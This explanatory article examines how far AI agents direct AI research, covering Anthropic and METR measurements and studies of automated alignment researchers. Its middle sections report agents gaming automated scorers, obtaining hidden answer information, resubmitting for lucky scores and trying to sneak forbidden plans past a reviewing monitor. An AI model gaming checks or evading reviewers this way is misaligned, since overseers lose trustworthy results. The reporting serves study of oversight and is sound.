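The 64% doesn't show that the model now has better research judgement than the researchers, because of how the moments were selected. If someone collected a chess grandmaster's worst moves and asked a club player for alternatives, the club player would often find a better one, because every move in the collection was bad. Anthropic says the test isn't a like-for-like comparison between model and human. The test uses the researcher's choice as a fixed baseline for comparing one model with the next.

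Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move had been strong. There the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. As a rough calculation, suppose that at every moment in a project the researcher either went astray or made a strong move, and that a model won 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second. The model would win more than half of all moments only if researchers went astray at least 68% of the time.

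A model with this record could still be a valuable adviser, because the percentages don't reflect how much time each suggestion saves or loses. Avoiding one detour might save days, while a slightly worse step at another moment might lose a few minutes. But nobody knows at the time whether the research is on a detour, so somebody has to decide when to take the model's suggestion, and that is itself a judgement about the direction of the research.

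A Claude judge might also favour suggestions that resemble its own. Anthropic ran the second set, the strong moments, partly to check for this. The judge didn't always prefer Claude's suggestions there, which rules out a blanket preference but not a milder one. The judge also knew how the researcher's step had turned out, whereas nobody had tried the model's. This probably helped the model on the detours, because its idea had no chance to go wrong, and the researcher on the strong moments. The true rates may therefore be closer together than 64% and 20%.

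The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, since both models were tested on the same moments. It is a fairly good sign of improvement in one kind of decision, though the sample is small. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. That question was even narrower, but the predictions were checked against actual results, so no model had to act as judge.

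Choosing which problems to work on is a bigger decision than choosing a next step, and Anthropic considers the objection that this choice matters most. Its first answer is that most progress in AI is incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which is work that Claude does well. So even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, each person could steer far more work than before. The second answer is that AI systems may acquire research taste after lacking it for a time, as happened with explaining jokes. The first answer supports keeping people in charge of direction, with more agents under each of them. Only the second supports replacing them, and it is an extrapolation. Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's methods could produce such judgement.

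### What people still decide

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which measures how far the transfer has gone inside the company. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that starts at AL0, where AI takes no part in a task, and rises through levels of assistance and collaboration. At AL4, AI "leads," completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. At AL5, it works without human involvement.

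Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and about 26% in August. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) also reports the August figure. By then, more than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, but none of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

For the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. According to IT之家, Claude then investigated how staff carry out these tasks and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude assigned the level. The two Claudes may share a tendency to overrate or underrate AI's contribution. The records may also be skewed, because a decision made over lunch leaves less trace than the code that follows from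 it.

In the sycophancy study, AL4 would correspond roughly to a person setting the goal and the measure and a supervisor agent doing the rest. The 26% therefore means that for about a quarter of the work, people now only set the task and watch over it, not that Claude chooses a quarter of Anthropic's research questions. A rise from almost nothing in six months is still very fast, if the ratings are right.

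In the same month, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still choose what to work on and which ideas and results to follow up, and they still decide whether to expand, halt or release a system.

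People also do a good deal below that level. OpenAI used an AI classifier to sort researchers' tasks by how long they would take a person and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. In the most recent six months, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. This count leaves out failed tasks and those for which the classifier could find no clear outcome. The unclear ones are likely to include much of the fuzzy work on which agents may need the most help. On the other hand, an intervention could be anything from a one-line hint to a change of plan, and restarting a job isn't steering.

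OpenAI also found that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. This is consistent with people doing the planning, but it is weak evidence for it. Planning would be a small share of the agents' text even if they did all of it, because dropping a project takes one sentence and implementing one can take thousands of lines.

### How far outsiders can check the companies' figures

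Anthropic and OpenAI produced nearly all of these figures about themselves, often using their own models as raters. Both companies have a commercial interest in seeming far ahead, but also an interest in seeming safe, which could tempt them to understate the automation.

In May 2026 METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing response as negative. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. Its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

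METR's other main objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it automated all of it. METR kept both this objection and the one about calibrated answers in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took account of corrections that Anthropic planned to make. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

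In that case, weak evidence supported a claim that automation had not gone far, so companies don't always err by overstating their progress. The same issue came up again in the autumn. In its August risk report, Anthropic said its progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2, the early-warning threshold in its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed low catastrophic risks, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

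The most thorough outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

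METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers. Employees gave much higher numbers in informal polls, where users of the best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because a gain for one person isn't a gain of the same size for the company (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

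METR's findings support the premise about scarce attention more than the one about judgement. Staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI as an assistant, although METR sees some signs that fully autonomous contributions will matter more soon. People were therefore still in charge when the doubling took place. It gives them more to supervise in the same time, but it doesn't show that AI could supervise in their place. The index also covers tasks that are easy to verify, which are the easiest for either people or AI to supervise.

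Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, it based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Anthropic also warned in the filing that it might lose visibility of some of its own processes, to the point where people find them hard to understand and control. To address this, the company's safety policy calls for it to record critical development work and use AI to check the records for security threats and concerning behaviour by staff and AI systems. Anthropic therefore plans to give more of the supervision to AI as research speeds up.

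Outsiders can't fully check METR's work either. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He agrees with many of the conclusions and accepts that the redactions make them harder to check, but argues that details of what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a road map" for going faster. He may well be right, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement.

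### What else could be measured

Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators of how automated AI research has become and how that affects oversight. They define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. A company with capable reviewers and good tools can still have a wide gap if it decides that using them takes too much time. The indicators below are the most relevant to who supervises whom, and the middle column explains each in plain language.

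| Indicator | What it could show | How to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI has begun to direct research as well as carry it out | Company records, surveys by outside organisations, confidential reports to governments |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether time saved on coding goes into checking | Time-tracking software, which outside organisations could build |
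| Lists of what AI systems have permission to do | Which actions no longer need a person's approval | Company records |
| Reviews of how well past oversight worked | How many defects in AI-produced work got past the checks | Company investigations, which take the most effort |
| Incidents of AI subversion | How often AI systems work against the people in charge | Company records, confidential reports to governments |
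| Researcher headcount and use of computing power | Whether computing is replacing research staff | Estimates by outsiders from public sources |

Without a company's cooperation, outsiders can get data only for the last row, which is the least direct indicator. The number of researchers can fall for many reasons, and it can stay stable even if researchers approve whatever the agents send them. Chan and colleagues advise against relying on any single indicator. For example, growing use of AI in high-stakes decisions would be more worrying if defects in AI-produced work were also rising.

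The reviews of past oversight are the hardest to carry out and would contribute the most to the argument about substitution. Anthropic's automation index and OpenAI's count of interventions measure how much people do, so both will show progress toward automation whenever people do less, even if the agents aren't reliable enough to justify it. To find out whether they are, someone has to go back to work that passed its checks and count the remaining mistakes.

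## Can AI direct research when results can be scored automatically?

Mistakes are easiest to count when a program can grade the result. An agent that gets a grade within hours can also see whether its last idea worked, so it may not need a person to tell it what to try next. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 tested this on AI alignment problems. In each, human researchers chose the problem and how to score results, and teams of automated alignment researchers (AARs) did most of the remaining work. AAR is Anthropic's name for an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments by itself.

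### A weak teacher and a strong student

The first study, from April, is about weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model when only a less capable one is available to supervise it. If AI systems come to understand more than people do, people will have to train them on judgements that are sometimes wrong. Researchers can imitate this with two existing models. A small model, the weak teacher, labels a set of examples and gets some wrong, and a larger model, the strong student, learns from those labels. A student that copies its teacher exactly will copy the mistakes too, so the researchers want a training method that gets the student to perform as well as it would with correct labels.

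Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a student with 4 billion. In the main task, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The measure of success was performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (method − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's accuracy, "ceiling" is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels, and "method" is the student's accuracy after training with the method being tested. Suppose the teacher's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 80%. A method that brings the student to 75% has a PGR of (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.75. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

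Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research. Their best PGR was 0.23, which would mean 64.6% accuracy in this example.

### Nine agents and a remote scorer

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it could write code and train models. The researchers had removed the correct labels from the sandboxes. To test a method, an agent sent its predictions to a scoring program on another machine, which returned the PGR. Agents could submit predictions any number of times. They also posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded code for the others to reuse.

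The system had no supervisor agent and no fixed sequence of steps. Each agent used the scores and the forum to decide for itself whether to analyse data, run a quick experiment or start a full training run.

The agents reached a best PGR of 0.97 (79.4% in the example) after five days and 800 cumulative hours of work. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000 for model use and training, or $22 per agent-hour.

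Some of the methods are easy to follow. One reached a PGR of 0.68 by training the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on all of them in smaller steps. The student learns the general pattern from the more reliable labels before it trains on the worse ones. Another reached 0.75 by keeping only the examples whose labels best fit how the student already represents the data internally. Wen and colleagues call that idea "alien", and they had expected many of the successful directions to fail.

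They also report that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than coming up with those solutions would have. This partly supports the premise that checking is easier than doing, although the scorer had already done much of the checking.

The agents had an advantage over the two authors because they could invent methods, while the authors tuned existing ones. The agents also worked about seven times as long as the authors, who spent 112 hours between them if they worked eight-hour days. The agents got much further, though by a rough estimate the cost may have been similar. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in its later study, the authors' time would have cost $16,800, before any computing.

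### Which kinds of steering helped

People chose the problem and the measure. The study tested several more detailed kinds of steering, but not what would happen if people hadn't made those two choices.

In the main comparison, the researchers gave each of nine agents a different broad research direction and let a second team of nine choose freely. The team with directions improved faster and reached a higher final PGR.

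The likely reason is that the other team's ideas converged. To measure this, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as filtering the data or training the student on its own predictions. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' spread across the families:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. If all nine agents work in one family, H is 0 bits. If six work in one family and three in another, it is about 0.9, and if each works in a different family, it is about 3.2. Without directions, the agents soon crowded into a few families, while the assigned directions kept the other team spread out.

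Nine copies of one model given the same problem will probably think of similar ideas first, which makes the ninth researcher less useful, much as correlated errors make a second check less useful. A short list of directions, given once at the start, was enough to counter this. But the experiment had only one team of each kind, so luck may explain some of the difference between them.

Two kinds of more detailed steering made results worse during development, though Wen and colleagues did not confirm either finding at full scale. One was a fixed workflow in which agents had to propose an idea, plan, write code, run a small test, train in full and analyse the results, in that order. It pushed agents into full training runs even when an idea depended on an assumption they hadn't tested. Agents without a workflow tended to test such assumptions first with a small experiment.

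The other was a pool of specific, ready-made ideas. These again clustered in a few families, and many that sounded principled didn't work. Agents required to carry them out wasted computing time they would otherwise have redirected after the first bad results. This suggests that a detailed plan made before any results come in is a poor guide, whoever writes it. However, Claude wrote these ideas, so the finding doesn't show that detailed ideas from people would do harm.

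Wen and colleagues answer the objection that AI systems lack research taste by arguing that if the final result is the only test of taste, a team may just need diversity. That is plausible for their problem, where each training run took less than two hours and a bad idea wasted little time. It is less convincing for research in which one experiment takes a year.

### Failed transfers and gamed scores

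The researchers tested two of the agents' ideas on new tasks, judging whether answers to maths and coding problems were correct. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. The idea with the highest PGR worked on both tasks. The second worked on maths but failed on coding, because it relies on what the student can do before training, and this student was much weaker at code.

A trial at production scale was less encouraging. When the team applied one of the best ideas to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the best configuration gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out too little of what the model knew because they tried only one simple way of asking it. They may be right, but the trial gives no evidence that the idea helps at that scale.

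Agents also gamed the scorer, raising their scores without solving the problem. They exploited accidental patterns in the data, took advantage of lucky results, and found unintended ways to get information about the correct answers. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they changed the environment to prevent them, agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

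Testing on data from a different source didn't always expose methods that exploited patterns in the training data. On the maths and coding tasks, some of these methods still scored well because the test data contained the same patterns. The researchers had therefore run the main search on the chat task instead, which was harder to game.

The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because agents could keep submitting to the same test until something scored well. It is unlikely to be mostly an artefact, since the top idea also worked on two tasks the agents hadn't been optimising for. But people had to choose those tasks and test the idea on them, because the agents' own score could not show how much of the result was an artefact.

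### Ten failures to repair

A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered ten familiar problems instead of one open problem. Agents retrained small open models to reduce failures such as sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on a single graphics processor.

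The researchers designed this system to keep agents from gaming the score. Each agent submitted a trained model and never saw the test questions. Before training, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method and the reasons for it, and it couldn't change the paper once the results were in. One Claude monitor read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. Another checked that the code matched the paper.

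The score combined three to five public benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, a method earned the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect score. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 of the three gaps has an ordinary average of 0.60 but a geometric mean of only 0.20. If any benchmark stays at or below its baseline, the overall score is 0.

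The stubborn chatbot in the invented sycophancy study would have received a 0 under this kind of scoring if someone had thought to include a test with valid corrections.

On another benchmark that the agents never saw, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then ran Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test, and a judge model rates the worst behaviour. The retrained models were safer for almost every failure and length of conversation. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap to perfect performance on the original benchmarks.

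The repairs probably had side effects. A method also had to pass a check that it didn't clearly lower the model's performance in general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. But the samples were so small that a method was rejected only if a score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in the repairs for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and every one of those methods passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that the model's abilities are unchanged.

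A separate Claude monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most cases involved resubmitting an unchanged method to get a luckier score, though some agents tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewing agent. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported result. The 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor detected. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

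They had more success with a production model than the April team did. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 but had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for this audit, while Anthropic's full training must also address many problems the audit doesn't cover, so the gap between the two models may be larger than the difference in scores.

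### The comparison with 28 researchers

To find out how people would do, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The team then implemented each idea and trained the model with it three times.

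The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures. The agents needed an average of 6.4 hours of searching to get ahead. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did 20% better on deception.

The contest was unequal, mainly because the researchers submitted a plan and never saw a result. When a method didn't work, the agents could read the scores, change something and submit again, which gave them about 150 scored methods for each failure. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. A researcher who could have run the check once might have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

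Picking the best of 150 results also inflates the winner's score. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high on average. The best human idea came from only about four ideas per failure, and the team trained each of those three times, so luck could inflate its score less.

On deception, the best human proposal and the best agent method both train the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives to a plain question. The agents' method adds pairs of examples that differ only in whether a statement is true, so that the model learns to correct only false statements. This refinement could easily have come from seeing earlier versions fail.

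The agents were also much cheaper, at about $4 an hour for model use. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They don't treat it as a direct comparison. Neither study let both people and agents invent methods and see their scores, so neither shows which would do better on equal terms.

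### Do agents need human ideas to start from?

Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs with one human-written idea each. The agents had to implement the idea faithfully and then improve it, but they could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

A further experiment, on jailbreaks, tested whether variety would help, as it had in April. The researchers compared seven teams with no human idea, seven that shared one, and seven in which each of the five agents started from a different one. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, but the difference was within the margin of error. Starting from five different ideas made the search more varied at first, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and all the teams later settled on similar approaches.

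Differences between the two tests could explain why this result seems to contradict the April study. The April agents got broad directions, while the later ones got detailed proposals. The April agents also worked on weak-to-strong supervision, an open problem on which the standard methods did badly, so a team that converged on one of those methods could miss something much better. The later study covered sycophancy and jailbreaks, which have published remedies that work fairly well, so agents that converge on one of them may lose little. In that study, 98% of the sycophancy methods built on an approach published in 2023. The April result comes from two teams and the later one from many more runs, so the benefit of broad directions needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

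All the later runs also drew on human ideas. Every run began with four agents that searched the literature and wrote a shared survey, which gave all the teams access to years of human research. As Chen and colleagues point out, their experiment tests whether a person needs to set the direction, not whether human ideas help.

Restricting the agents' training methods did have a large effect. On sycophancy, agents that could use any method closed 26.4% of the gap. Agents limited to the simplest kind of training, on example answers, closed only 4.5%, even though they could build any data they liked. Agents allowed one more technique closed 18.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large, and they agree with April's preliminary finding that detailed instructions about how to work can hold agents back.

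### What is left to whoever writes the score

An automatic score can replace much of the checking and most of the short-term direction in research. Spending half an hour on each of the 1,601 methods would take a person about 100 working days, while the scorer and the monitors processed them as they came in. The agents also chose the next experiment without human approval. Of the six decisions in a research project, they took over designing and running experiments and most of the day-to-day interpretation.

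The choice of measure mattered more because the agents pursued it so effectively. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but on two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and did worse than the untrained model on the other. Three larger teams, each scored on a single jailbreak benchmark, also improved on it but on average gained almost nothing on the others.

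A score can also reward the wrong solution. In two week-long runs on larger models, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The easiest way to look safer on all ten is to refuse more requests, including harmless ones. The researchers expected this and rejected any model that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original. In one of the runs, the best model that passed scored 21.6, while a rejected one scored 48.0. Without this check, the search would have favoured the less helpful model.

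Even a well-designed score may stop being informative near the top. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited the untrained model and methods from different parts of the ranking. Audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Above the lowest tenth | 7.0 | 5.6 |
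| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all the improvement in the audit came in the lower half of the ranking. On deception, the top-ranked method was no safer than one from the middle. The benchmarks may not identify safer methods beyond that point, or the small models may have little room left to improve. Eight audited methods are too few to tell which. An agent that sees only the score can't notice when a rising score has stopped meaning safer behaviour, so someone else has to.

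Designing a good score also takes work. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses to check that the answers were right and that the test brought out the failure. They also had to choose models that showed each failure clearly enough to measure an improvement. The study's blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, contrasts "an objective benchmark" with "a fallible human" as the judge of whether a fix works. The current paper instead contrasts evaluations fixed in advance with open-ended human judgement. This wording is more accurate, because fallible people choose the benchmarks and AI models grade some of the answers.

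Some failures have no benchmark, perhaps because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a test. The agents then have no score to optimise. Chen and colleagues also say that their results may not extend to the hard-to-supervise tasks that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. Chen and colleagues' agents made the progress they did partly because other researchers had already spent years working out how to measure sycophancy, deception and other failures.

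## Can AI direct research when nothing scores the results?

Many research questions have no benchmark. Someone who asks how a neural network plans its moves can run experiments and collect plenty of data, but no metric measures how good the resulting explanation is. A list of every calculation in the network would be perfectly accurate but teach a reader very little. An agent working on such a question has to judge which results matter and what to try next, or get that judgement from another agent.

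Two studies from 2026 tested agents on work of this kind, and their results seem to conflict. In one, agents rediscovered most of the main findings of three published papers without seeing the papers. In the other, agents wrote two papers that experts firmly rejected. People supplied the research question in both, so neither tested whether agents can choose one.

### A supervisor that enforces commitment

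Wenyu Du and Stephen Chung ran the first study, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, in Station, their research environment, which has no central controller. Each run had six agents: three running Gemini 3.1 Pro, two running Claude Opus 4.8 and one running GPT-5.5. They worked for 300 time steps, or ticks, with no internet access and no human help. The agents described experiments to a coding assistant, which ran them. An AI reviewer decided which of the agents' papers they could publish in an internal archive. At the end of the run, another agent combined the findings into a report of about 8,000 words.

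Du and Chung worried that agents would give up on hard questions too soon, so they added two mechanisms to Station, one of which is a supervisor agent. When an agent running a GPT model publishes a paper and Station has no supervisor, that agent takes the job and gives up its own research, since a supervisor can't run experiments or publish. Each of the other agents then sends it a proposal that must name a research direction, explain why a human researcher would care about it, and promise to stay with it for at least 60 ticks. The supervisor normally checks on each agent every 10 ticks. If an agent reports bugs or negative results and asks to change direction early, the supervisor must refuse unless the work is impossible to continue, for instance because an essential software package is missing.

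The supervisor has little control over quality. Its instructions are to approve most first proposals and return one only if it omits a required part or is clearly unrelated to the task. An agent that submits a complete proposal therefore gets 60 protected ticks to work on it, even if the question is dull.

The other mechanism, Meta Reflection, requires each agent to review its own record every 50 ticks, as an outside expert would. Station picks a topic for the review, such as whether the agent has overclaimed, or whether it changes direction too often or too rarely. Some reviews must produce new ideas or a 60-tick plan, so Meta Reflection provides some of the direction that the supervisor is not allowed to give.

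This clearly helped in one case. An agent was studying how a game-playing network keeps track of walls and corridors, which never move. During a reassessment, the agent recognised that this had little to do with planning, and it used the same method to study the boxes that the network has to push.

### What the agents rediscovered

The three tasks came from papers presented as talks at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One was to find out whether a network that learned box-pushing puzzles by trial and error forms internal plans. Another was to test whether a language model's outputs for many different texts reduce to a few underlying patterns, which mathematicians call low-rank structure. The last was to work out how recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time and have limited memory, store and forget what they have read.

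Before any runs, Du and Chung divided each paper's main results into 10 to 12 findings. The agents received the question and experimental materials but not the results. A finding counted as recovered only if the final report stated much the same thing and supported it with experimental evidence. Codex Multiagent-v2 and AI Scientist-v2 got the same questions and at least as much experiment time on average. The table shows the average share of findings recovered over three runs. For AI Scientist-v2, it shows the range across three versions, each using a different model.

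| Task | Findings | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a game-playing network | 11 | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Low-rank structure in a language model | 12 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Memory in recurrent networks | 10 | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

Station's agents were better at describing what is there than at explaining or using it. On the planning task, they recovered 99% of the findings about what one can read from the network's internal state, but only about 60% of those about changing that state to alter the plan. They also missed that the network plans both forward from the boxes and backward from their targets. On the language model task, they found all the evidence that the patterns exist but recovered only 18.5% of the findings about using them to predict or generate text.

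The average was 61.2% after 100 ticks and rose only 1.5 points over the next 200. Since tripling the length of the run helped so little, agents probably didn't miss the deeper findings just because they ran out of time.

The planning paper came out in April 2025, and some of the models' training data is more recent, so some of the models may have seen it during training. This probably doesn't explain much of the result. Models gave few of the findings when Du and Chung asked for them directly, and the comparison systems, which ran the same models, also found few.

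A GPT-5.5 agent graded each report three times against the list of findings. As a check, an author of the planning paper graded six of the reports without knowing which system had produced them, and agreed with the AI grader on 64 of 66 judgements. That is reassuring, but the check covers only one of the three tasks. Four of the six reports came from the comparison systems, which recovered so few of the findings that most of the correct answers were probably an easy "no."

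### How much the supervisor contributed

Du and Chung tested the two mechanisms by removing both and running the planning task three more times. Recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, or from about 8.3 findings to 6.4. The biggest loss was in findings about changing the network's plans, which required agents to build on their own earlier results.

The experiment removed the supervisor and the reassessment together, so it cannot show which one mattered. Either may have produced the whole benefit, or they may work only in combination. Three runs of one task are also a small sample.

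The records of what agents did are only a little more helpful. Agents stayed with a research project for 67.0 ticks on average with both mechanisms and 55.5 without them. But the supervisor forbids most early changes, so the difference shows that agents obeyed the rule, not that the rule led to better research. Agents ran experiments that deepened or tested their current direction after 71.7% of the 92 reassessments. It is hard to know how much of this the reassessments caused without a comparable figure for ordinary periods.

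Even without either mechanism, Station recovered three times as many planning findings as the best comparison system (57.9% against 19.2%), so the two mechanisms account for roughly a third of its lead on that task. The rest must come from other differences, such as Station's mix of models from three companies and its agents' freedom to choose their own directions. Each comparison system depends on one model and a central plan. Du and Chung don't claim to know which of these differences matters.

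### The pull towards easy questions

A common mistake in research is to study what is easiest to measure. It is called the streetlight effect, after the man who looks for his lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. Agents without a score seem especially prone to it, because they need some sign of progress and a question with a numerical answer gives them one within minutes. Station requires each proposal to include a paragraph on why its question is important, but such a paragraph is easy to write for almost any question.

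The original paper behind the recurrent network task explains how networks hold information and then forget it. Station's agents often tried to raise the networks' memory scores instead, which is easier because each change to a network produces a new score. They recovered only 7.4% of the findings about how the more complex networks abruptly forget.

The supervisor did nothing to prevent this, because improving memory is a legitimate research direction and the agents kept to it. A rule against changing direction stops agents from dropping easy questions as well as hard ones.

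Station's reassessment prompts include a list of what Du and Chung call "attractor tasks", which absorb effort and rarely lead anywhere. In these tasks, agents try to prove that an apparently hopeless method is hopeless, build one diagnostic tool after another, or make small adjustments to whatever currently works best. All three reliably produce something to report. In the sycophancy study, the equivalent would be an agent that measures the flip rate on more and more question sets without investigating why the chatbot gives in.

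Du and Chung also asked an author of the planning paper to rate 24 of the agents' research proposals that didn't overlap with the paper's findings. The author scored 18 of them 1 or 2 out of 5, commenting that they focused on minor details that would reveal little about the main question.

This is only one person's opinion, and someone who has spent months on a problem may undervalue other approaches to it. The sample also leaves out proposals that matched the paper, which the author would probably have rated higher. The rater was either Chung, who is one of the planning paper's five authors, or one of his co-authors, so they weren't a complete outsider. But a collaborator of Chung's would have had more reason to be generous than harsh.

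Two further tasks had no published paper to check the results against, so people had to go through the output and pick out what looked interesting. One was about subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a trait, such as a preference for cats, to another through training data that seems unrelated to it. The agents found that the trait transfers best when training adjusts a moderate number of parameters. Human researchers had independently reported the same pattern, which seemed to confirm it. Later work by Lawrence Feng found that the pattern disappears with enough data and a learning rate tuned for each setting, so the agreement between agents and people did not show that it holds generally.

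The other task was to reduce errors in models that answer questions about images. The agents' method raised one model's score from 28 to 35 correct answers out of 40. When Du and Chung tried it on 1,000 new examples, the same model improved by only 0.8 percentage points, though three other models gained between 1.2 and 12.7. The idea seems sound, but the agents' small test gave a poor estimate of how much it would help.

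### Two papers that the experts rejected

The second study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), introduced a stricter test called shadow evaluation. The researchers give an agent the central question of a good paper that isn't yet public, and the paper's authors review what the agent writes as if it were a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

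They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, another leading machine learning conference. One was about whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each by adjusting the model's parameters. The goal of the other was an alarm that warns when a model that predicts from tables of data is becoming less accurate on new data. The alarm had to stay silent when the data had changed harmlessly.

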